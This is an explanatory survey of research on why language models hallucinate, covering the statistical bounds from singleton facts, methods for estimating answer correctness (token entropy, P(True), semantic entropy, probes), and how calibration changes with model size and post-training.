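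Models with search do far better on simple look-ups. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with search reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, close to the ceiling set by the test's faulty items. The conversations in their study are harder partly because errors carry over. On the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. In the research conversations, 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn came up again, depending on the model. In programming, the rates fell in later turns, as conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing a single function.

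On about 120 claims from ten replies, the judge agreed with two human readers 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while the readers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. To save money, the researchers judged only 100 of the 250 conversations in each citation subject and up to five claims per reply. This is enough to establish the large differences between models but not differences of a point or two.

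### The statistical limit on pretrained models

These experiments don't show whether enough parameters would remove factual errors. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that errors about some facts would remain however many parameters a model had, even if its training text contained no falsehoods. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid.

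Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text as valid if this probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Theorem 1 is:

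**err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ**

- **err** is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- **err<sub>iiv</sub>** is the share of items that the model misjudges on the "is it valid?" test.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for facts like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- **δ** is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts from the accepted group and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

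The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model accepts an error as valid, it must generate that text with a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the rate of generated errors as to the rate of misjudgements. If the model rejects many valid texts, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they receive at most |V|/|E|. A calibrated model generates rejected texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Valid texts can make up very little of this rejected output, so most of it has to be errors.

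The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model has learned that everyone has a birthday but hasn't learned anyone's, so it gives all 365 dates the same probability. Every statement falls below the cut-off, so the model rejects them all and is wrong about the valid half of the test. Its δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 363/364. The model's actual error rate is 364/365.

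Calibration in the sense of a small δ differs from the calibration of stated confidence in the previous section. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the training loss.

A model avoids the limit when it stops imitating its training text. If 10% of the replies in the training distribution are "I don't know", and post-training makes a model give this reply to everything, the model makes no errors. It always generates an accepted text, while the training distribution does so 10% of the time, so δ is 0.9 and cancels the rest of the bound. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-aligned model to be badly calibrated in this sense. Such a model could still attach well-calibrated confidences to the answers it gives.

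OpenAI stated in an earlier version of the paper that the analysis also covers reasoning models and models that search. The inequality holds for any system that assigns probabilities to texts, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small and the system misclassifies many statements. A model that can look up a birthday doesn't have to rely on memory, and δ is no longer small once post-training has taught a model to abstain.

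### Facts that appear only once

A further theorem turns this limit into a number that researchers can estimate from the training text. It concerns arbitrary facts, whose answers follow no pattern. Let the singleton rate, sr, be the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any method of learning from N examples produces a model for which

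**err ≥ sr − 2/min|E<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

where |E<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to question c. The two middle terms are small when each question has many wrong answers and the training set is large. With 100 million examples about birthdays, they come to about 0.02. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model will therefore err on at least 18% of birthday questions, or roughly 20%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method does no worse than about 20%, so the bound can hardly be improved. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90 and the bound is worthless.

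The argument is about facts that models never saw, not facts they saw once and forgot. If 20% of the examples in the training text are singletons, an example removed at random has a 20% chance of stating a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. The next example from the same source is about as likely to concern someone new, and a model that answers a question about that person can only guess. Statisticians have long used the share of things seen once to estimate the share not yet seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

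The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so a larger network trained on the same text can't beat it while remaining calibrated. More text can help, but the singleton rate is a poor measure of progress because the theorem assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text. If a developer adds a newspaper's obituary archive, the model can learn thousands of birthdays, so it should make fewer errors on a fixed list of people that includes some from the archive. But most of the new facts are singletons, so the singleton rate may rise, along with the predicted error rate on the wider range of people that the text now covers.

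The theorem also assumes that every training example is true, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. Kalai and colleagues expect real pretrained models to do worse than the bound where the training text contains errors or states facts in many ways. The bound may be too pessimistic where facts are related, since a model could work out some answers it never saw. *Innovation* (2026) identifies a different limitation in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, from which the singleton result was developed. The framework defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination.

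In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship experimentally ("monofact" is their word for a singleton fact). They first used very simple models that predict each item in a list from the item before it. Each list was a film fact, with items such as an actor, a co-star, a title and a director. Miao and Kearns drew 10,000 facts for each model and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound would require a rise to nearly 100% if the models were perfectly calibrated, but miscalibration also increased, which lowers the bound. The numerical relationship varied so much between kinds of model that Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

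They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again went with fewer false statements. They also tested the calibration term by deliberately miscalibrating a model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In T5-small, one of the four, hallucination fell by about 40% while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. The model improved by generating well-learned facts more often, which it can do when writing freely but not when it has to answer a question about a particular person. In the two GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8 to 10%.

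This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weak evidence for its size in a commercial model, which learns from real text at a much larger scale. The published paper lists A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala, as reviewers, so the check was not fully independent of the theory. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) builds on the same framework and still cites these simulations as its empirical support.

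### Whether larger models avoid fewer questions

Any gain from greater knowledge shrinks if a model also becomes more likely to guess. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported such a change in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared successive models from several families on whether errors occurred on the tasks that people find hard, how often the models avoided questions, and whether rewording a question changed the result. Early models often avoided questions, whereas larger models with more post-training gave plausible wrong answers much more often. People checking the answers frequently missed the errors on difficult questions.

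The models did better on tasks that people find easy, but they weren't reliable at any level of difficulty. Larger models could solve hard problems yet still fail at simple ones. In AlphaGalileo's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that human supervision can't solve the problem, because people rely on the models too much and don't recognise errors at different levels of difficulty.

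The title attributes the decline to two changes, size and training to follow instructions, but developers usually made both at once, so comparing finished models can't show that size alone made them avoid fewer questions. Early models may also have avoided some questions they would have got right. The study could not cover models released while it was in progress, so Zhou and colleagues separately collected dozens of failures by newer ones, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. These examples show that such errors still occurred, but not how often, because they were chosen for being failures.

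Avoidance need not fall in later models. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA themselves in 2026, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and the older o4-mini declined 2.6%. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, it declined 1.5% and was wrong on 76.7%. Its parameters were the same in both runs, so the instructions caused the entire difference. The trend that Zhou and colleagues found is therefore better understood as a result of how developers trained models at the time than as a law of scale. Still, larger models can guess more readily, as Claude 3 Opus did compared with Claude 3 Haiku.

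### Errors that scale removes and errors that remain

Scale is most effective against errors in patterns. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can't use "she" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the word is too far back. If sentences about men and women are equally common, it errs at least half the time. A model that can take in the whole sentence avoids this problem, and more examples of a regular pattern help it further. Scale also helps with frequent facts. Training text states every country's capital many times, so the singleton bound sets no minimum error rate for capitals, and models rarely get them wrong.

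Most titles of books and articles should appear more than once in the training text, because authors list their work on web pages and CVs and other authors cite it. Yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. More parameters could plausibly help, because the titles are in the text but the model has failed to retain them.

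Adding parameters can't teach a model a fact that is missing from its training text. Adding text can, but only if the new text contains that fact, and Fan and colleagues point out that new niche facts keep appearing. Nothing a developer adds can supply a birthday that was never recorded, or the year Napoleon won at Waterloo, since he lost that battle.

Models may make more errors about facts they have partly learned than about facts they have not learned at all. Fan and colleagues put 350 short questions to models, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and to give wrong answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a real but obscure name is just familiar enough to prompt a guess. Li describes a case that fits this explanation. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised Hackergame, a student hacking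 contest in China, but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest. Newer models had learned those names. But as models store more, they presumably also partly learn other facts that were previously absent, and a wrong guess about those facts becomes likelier than an abstention.

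## How a model can estimate whether its own answer is right

Researchers can estimate whether a model's answer is right from the probabilities of its tokens, the model's replies to questions about the answer, the agreement among repeated answers, and the model's internal activity. These signals usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but several fail on errors that a model makes every time with high confidence.

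### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Each extra token lowers this product, so researchers often average the log probabilities instead to avoid penalising long answers. They also use entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely.

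Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model calculates them anyway. However, *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) points out that commercial services hide the probabilities of the tokens in a model's reasoning.

A bigger problem is that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. When asked for the French capital, a model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" even if it gives almost none to any other city. It's also possible that only a few tokens are informative. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that entropy is close to zero at most steps and rises sharply at a handful, where the model commits to one answer. An average over the whole answer can hide those steps.

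Low entropy doesn't always mean that a model knows the answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can make something up with low entropy, and that a model trained to say "I don't know" also says it with low entropy. On questions about citations, answers with lower entropy were more likely to be wrong.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Much of the later research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). It tested models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model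 chose that option too rarely. Comparing the given options is evidently easier than recognising that all of them are wrong.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" introduced a measure called P(True) for questions without multiple-choice options. The model writes an answer, then receives the question again with that answer and chooses whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). The basic version adds one short step.

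The researchers tried this on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, Python programming and passages with a missing word. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general. With a fixed prompt of six hand-written examples, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was badly calibrated, and almost every arithmetic answer scored above 50%. Replacing those examples with 20 from the same task mainly improved the calibration.

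Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking whether one of them was right also helped, though less for long answers such as programs. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked to judge the answer "James Monroe" to a question about the third president of the United States, but the list of attempts contains Thomas Jefferson twice. This method requires generating five answers instead of one.

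Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. A model has trouble rejecting its own wrong answers because it produced them by choosing what it rated as likely.

### Asking whether it knows the answer

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two-thirds. They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict this share. Preparing such a predictor takes a lot of compute, but each prediction takes little because the model doesn't have to write an answer first.

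P(IK) measures a model's chance of being right, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. For example, if a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks at random, it will be right about three-quarters of the time, even if it doesn't know which numbers are composite. The chance of being right is still what matters for deciding when to abstain.

The predictor also responded to new information. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame to the prompt raised it to 78%. Correct hints for maths problems also raised P(IK), and wrong hints raised it by less.

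P(IK) only partly generalized to other kinds of question. The table compares a predictor trained only on trivia with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing-word questions and Python functions. Neither was trained on school maths.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
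| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the predictor trained on trivia ranked the questions very well but was no longer well calibrated. On missing words it did badly at both, giving low probabilities to nearly every question. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Training on four tasks fixed this, but it made the predictor overconfident on school maths, where it had been mostly underconfident. A developer who relies on P(IK) therefore needs training questions that resemble the ones users will ask.

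### Confidence in words

The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is right. This adds only a few tokens and works with any chatbot. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) compared this method with P(True) for predicting which of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were right on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The two methods had nearly the same AUROC, 0.805 and 0.807. Both were poorly calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 0.16 and 0.22.

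A model's written reasoning can also help estimate whether its answer is right. Pandey and colleagues divide the number of hedging expressions, such as "maybe", by one more than the number of checking expressions, such as "let me verify". Across seven models, answers whose reasoning contained no hedging were right 96% of the time. These made up a quarter of all answers, but the share ranged from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so accepting only answers without hedging is of little use for some models.

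### Agreement among samples

A model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this to measure a model's uncertainty while ignoring differences of wording. The model answers the same question several times, and a second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy across the groups measures how uncertain the first model is about the meaning of its answer.

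Their example is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose ten answers, each worded differently, fall into three meanings: six name G12C, three name G12D and one names another protein. In the version of the method that only counts answers,

**semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers with a meaning) × ln(that share)**

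The three groups contribute 0.6 × 0.51, 0.3 × 1.20 and 0.1 × 2.30, which add up to 0.90. The result would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. A measure that treated every wording as a separate answer would also give 2.30 here, overstating the model's uncertainty.

The fuller version weights answers by their token probabilities, but the counting version performs about as well and needs only the text of the answers. Both depend on grouping the answers by meaning, which can go wrong. For a question about the launch of a television service, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as having different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

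The main drawback of this method is the amount of computation it requires. Farquhar and colleagues use ten answers per question, and comparing them takes more computation. Pandey and colleagues consider this prohibitive for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer.

### Classifiers trained on internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Researchers can record them for many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. The probe is often just a weighted sum of the activations. It needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, but once trained it adds almost no computation. In *LLM Microscope* (2025), activations at the first token of an answer predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the answer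 would be right, so a system could in principle stop before writing the rest.

Like P(IK), probes do worse on questions that differ from those they were trained on. Farquhar and colleagues found this when they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it requires no training on labelled answers.

### How the methods compare

The table shows AUROC values from four studies. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions with free-form answers. Pandey and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on three multiple-choice tests. The MMLU column comes from Xiao and colleagues, and the TruthfulQA column from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). TruthfulQA questions invite common misconceptions.

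| Signal | Free-form answers | Multiple-choice reasoning | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.691 | – | – | – |
| P(True) | 0.698 | – | 0.807 | – |
| Verbalised confidence | – | 0.745 | 0.805 | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.741 | – | 0.58 |
| Probe on activations | 0.687 | – | – | 0.77–0.92 |
| Length of reasoning | – | 0.696 | – | – |
| Hedging plus verbalised confidence | – | 0.790 | – | – |
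| Separate model trained on past answers | – | – | 0.857–0.890 | – |

Values are comparable only within a column, because the questions and models differ between columns. No method was best on every test. Semantic entropy was clearly ahead on free-form answers but did no better than the model's stated percentage confidence on multiple-choice tests, perhaps because single-letter answers have little variation in wording for it to remove. The combined score of Pandey and colleagues beat semantic entropy with about a tenth of the computation. Its lead over a simpler combination, length of reasoning plus stated confidence (0.775), was small enough to be due to chance.

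### The known-entity circuit

The methods above detect doubt but don't explain where it comes from. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced part of the mechanism behind it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, and followed how they strengthen or suppress one another.

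The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks a question. If the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the default, and the model answers. If it names Michael Batkin, an invented person, the default stays on and the model says it doesn't know him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model claimed he played chess.

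This suggests that a confident error can arise without any interference when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model lacks the particular fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The same mechanism would explain why models in the study by Fan and colleagues abstained on invented artworks but guessed about obscure real ones.

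The interventions are good evidence that these features control whether the model answers. They don't show how many everyday errors arise this way, because the study examined only one model on a few prompts. Its tracing method also gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

Suppose a model has learned a wrong answer so well that it gives that answer 98% of the time. The chance that ten samples will all give it is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82%, and when they do, semantic entropy is zero. The token probabilities will be high too. A right answer that the model gives 98% of the time produces the same signals, so no cut-off on either one can reject the error and keep the right answer.

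Common misconceptions produce errors of this kind, because the training text repeats them. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the average semantic entropy on TruthfulQA was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. That gap is too small to be useful for telling them apart, as the AUROC of 0.58 in the table shows.

Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to catch such errors. They target "confabulations", which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change from one sample to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term for nearly the opposite, an error that the model makes, without expressing doubt, on every rewording of a question.

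A model can also be confidently wrong when it has the right answer stored. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected facts that a model reliably got right when asked directly, then asked for them again in slightly different prompts that imitated natural use. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting errors were high-certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. Token probability and semantic entropy both missed such errors. Measured by semantic entropy, the post-trained version of Mistral-7B was certain in 23% of its errors on one trivia set and 31% on another.

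These percentages are shares of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, and the share among all errors could be quite different. "Certain" here means above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which can be well below 100%. The high-certainty errors recurred across prompt styles much more often than random samples of errors did, so they weren't random noise. Post-training also seemed to make models more certain of their wrong answers. In the original Mistral model, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the post-trained version about 20% had at least 0.9.

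A misleading document can have the same effect. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took questions with supporting passages and had a language model rewrite the passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Given these passages, three models that had mostly answered correctly on their own gave consistently wrong answers to many of the questions, and their measured uncertainty stayed low. A model that reads a false page during a search may therefore become wrong without becoming less sure.

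The measured rate of repeated errors depends partly on the test. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's main answer. It samples at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likelier tokens. If a model gives 80% probability to a wrong one-word answer and 20% to the right one, this setting changes the split to 94% and 6%. All 15 samples then repeat the error 40% of the time, compared with 3.5% at a temperature of 1. Some errors can therefore look fully consistent even when the model gives other answers a fair amount of probability.

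*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* gives another reason to think part of the problem is tractable. In nine Qwen and Llama models, 16% to 47% of wrong outputs came after a step where the model gave the right concept a probability of at least 20%. A strict cut-off on the probability at that step could catch many of these errors but would also reject some right answers.

For the remaining errors, a system needs more than repeated answers to the same prompt. Rewording the question should expose many of the errors that Simhi and colleagues collected, since the models answered correctly when asked directly. Rewording would help much less with a misconception that persists however the question is worded. The obvious remedy there is to consult an outside source.

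Probes may help with both kinds of error. They reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, and a probe that Simhi and colleagues trained on high-certainty errors beat general methods by 1% to 5%. But a probe on TruthfulQA might partly learn to recognize questions about misconceptions. Chi and colleagues (2025) also found that when a model retrieves a wrong fact, its internal state looks the same as when it retrieves a right one. If that holds generally, no probe can reliably catch an error the model learned in training.

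### Whether a model has privileged access to its own knowledge

A model's estimate of whether it knows an answer might rest only on how hard the question looks, just as anyone can guess that a model is more likely to know where Dante was born than where an obscure poet was. If so, another model could make the estimate just as well. Privileged access would mean that the model's own state contains information about its answer that an outsider can't get from the question.

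Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models recognise their own knowledge, using two 12-billion-parameter models of identical design trained on different text. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 46% and B's was 41%. On those that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. Each model was slightly better at recognising its own knowledge, but a predictor with full access to that knowledge would have shown a far larger gap.

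Xiao and colleagues argue that a model has little or no privileged access to whether its own answers are right. They trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer an MMLU question correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, because Qwen knew more of the material.

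The comparison without answers can't show much about how well the models can judge themselves. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would score about as well as either model. The practical result is stronger. An outside checker that has seen enough past answers can do better than asking a model how sure it is. Xiao and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the record of Llama-3.1-8B's right and wrong answers, and it predicted new ones with an AUROC of 0.857. Training it on the records of eight models raised this to 0.890.

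In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the findings. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. On complete test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models they studied were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so evidence that one model knows an answer is also good evidence that the other does. This overlap could hide any information about a model's correctness that only its own activations contain.

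They then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage grew in later layers, as one would expect if it reflected whether the model had retrieved a memory. There was no advantage on maths problems.

The size of this gap is hard to interpret because selecting questions where the models disagree lowers the outside probe's performance. On these questions, a sign that the outside model knows the answer predicts that the other model doesn't. The gap still indicates that activations contain some information specific to each model, because without such information the selection could not produce a gap.

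A probe's success doesn't mean the model uses the same information when it states its confidence. Ashuach and colleagues describe work by Binder and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could. That advantage was mostly limited to simple tasks and did not reliably extend to unfamiliar ones. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the information is often present but unused, because the spread of a model's answers detected errors better than the model's own verdict on them did.

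## Whether self-assessment improves as models grow

Larger models often have lower calibration error. Among small models, though, the error falls with size mainly because accuracy rises towards a stated confidence that hardly changes. Whether larger models are also better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones depends on the model family, the questions and how researchers obtain the confidence estimates.

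### From image classifiers to GPT-4

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a 5-layer one but much more overconfident. They traced the problem to the training loss. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence, which makes it too confident about new images.

Later classifiers did not follow this pattern. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding filters that older networks relied on. Calibration also worsened less as models grew in the newer designs. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture has a major effect on calibration, because model size and the amount of pretraining did not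 fully explain the difference.

A language model's calibration also depends on its stage of training. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Kadavath and colleagues, who found good calibration in large models, had mostly tested them before post-training. Nearly all the recent tests use post-trained models, so their results can differ from the earlier ones even if size has the same effect on both kinds of model.

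### Why pretraining favours calibration

At each step of pretraining, the model's loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose only two tokens are possible in some context, and the model gives 90% to one that occurs 70% of the time. Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 2.30, or about 0.76. Lowering the 90% to 70% would cut the loss to 0.61. Like the Brier score, this loss is a proper scoring rule, so training pushes the model towards probabilities that match the true frequencies. A small model can benefit from this as much as a large one, because a model that hasn't learned a fact still lowers its loss by spreading its probability over the candidates.

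A model can be calibrated on tokens without being calibrated on answers, since many wordings can express the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) sample many answers, group them by meaning, and treat the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They argue that if a model can easily tell before answering how its answers would divide among the meanings, correcting any miscalibration over meanings would be an easy way to lower the token loss, so pretraining should already have done it. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a pretrained model answers directly, and worse calibration when it has to reason at length first, because it can't foresee where the reasoning will lead. Their experiments supported both predictions and also showed that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning damaged calibration.

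Neither argument applies to confidence stated in words. When a pretrained model continues a text with "I'm 90% sure", it is predicting what the writer would write, and the writer may be far more or far less reliable on the subject than the model.

### Why preference training can damage it

Preference training has a different target. In a common version, developers train a second model to predict how highly people would rate a reply. They then adjust the language model to earn high predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The ideal result of this procedure is

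**new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)**

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a calibrated model gives 60% to one answer and 40% to another, and the rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. With β at 0.1, the probability of the first answer rises to 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. This is a sensible way to earn reward. A model that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time, while one that samples each answer in proportion to its old probability is right 52% of the time.

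Under the same rule, a 70–30 split with rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 becomes more than 99 to 1. The model still ranks the answer that started at 70% above the one that started at 60%, so its discrimination is intact, but it is now overconfident about both. Real preference training is messier and can also change the ranking, but the example shows how post-training could damage calibration and still preserve the information about which answers are doubtful.

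### Five results that seem to conflict

Studies from 2026 appear to disagree on whether self-assessment improves with model size. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) found that calibration error falls as models grow, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reported lower uncertainty in larger models. But *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) found that larger models had worse Brier scores once accuracy was equal. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) found that discrimination did not depend on size, whereas Pandey and colleagues found that it improved with size.

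| Study | Models (parameters) | Questions | Source of confidence | Change as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | 11 from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families (0.5–14 billion) | ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA | Stated percentage | ECE falls, e.g. from 0.50 to 0.02 for Qwen2.5 on ARC |
| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion), DeepSeek-V3 | Trivia, school maths, programming | 21 methods | Estimated uncertainty falls |
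| Hager and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Gemma 3 (12 billion), Phi-4 (14 billion) | MMLU-Pro, at 54.3% accuracy for each model | Probe on activations | Brier score rises |
| Kapikiran and colleagues | Five models, from Ministral 3 (3 billion) to GPT-4.1 (size undisclosed) | TruthfulQA, MMLU, medical exams | Best of nine methods per model | AUROC stays between 0.62 and 0.74 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Qwen3 (4 and 14 billion), GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) | Reasoning puzzles, graduate science, MMLU-Pro | Hedging in the reasoning plus stated percentage | AUROC rises from 0.77 to 0.84 |

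Much of the disagreement comes from comparing four different measures: calibration error, average uncertainty, the Brier score and AUROC.

### Accuracy catches up with a fixed confidence

Shen asked each model for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The table shows results for the five Qwen2.5 models.

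| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

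ECE falls by a factor of more than 20 on ARC as models grow, but the larger models aren't more cautious. If a model is overconfident at every level it states, its accuracy and its ECE add up to its average confidence. For these models the sum is between 83% and 98%, with no steady trend. Across all 11 models and both tests, the median stated confidence is between 80% and 100%. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence.

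If this explanation is right, calibration error should return on harder questions, and it does. The 14-billion-parameter model has an ECE of 0.023 on ARC but 0.129 on TruthfulQA. A developer who saw only the ARC figure might think the model could tell when it was likely to be wrong, when its usual confidence just happened to match its accuracy on those questions.

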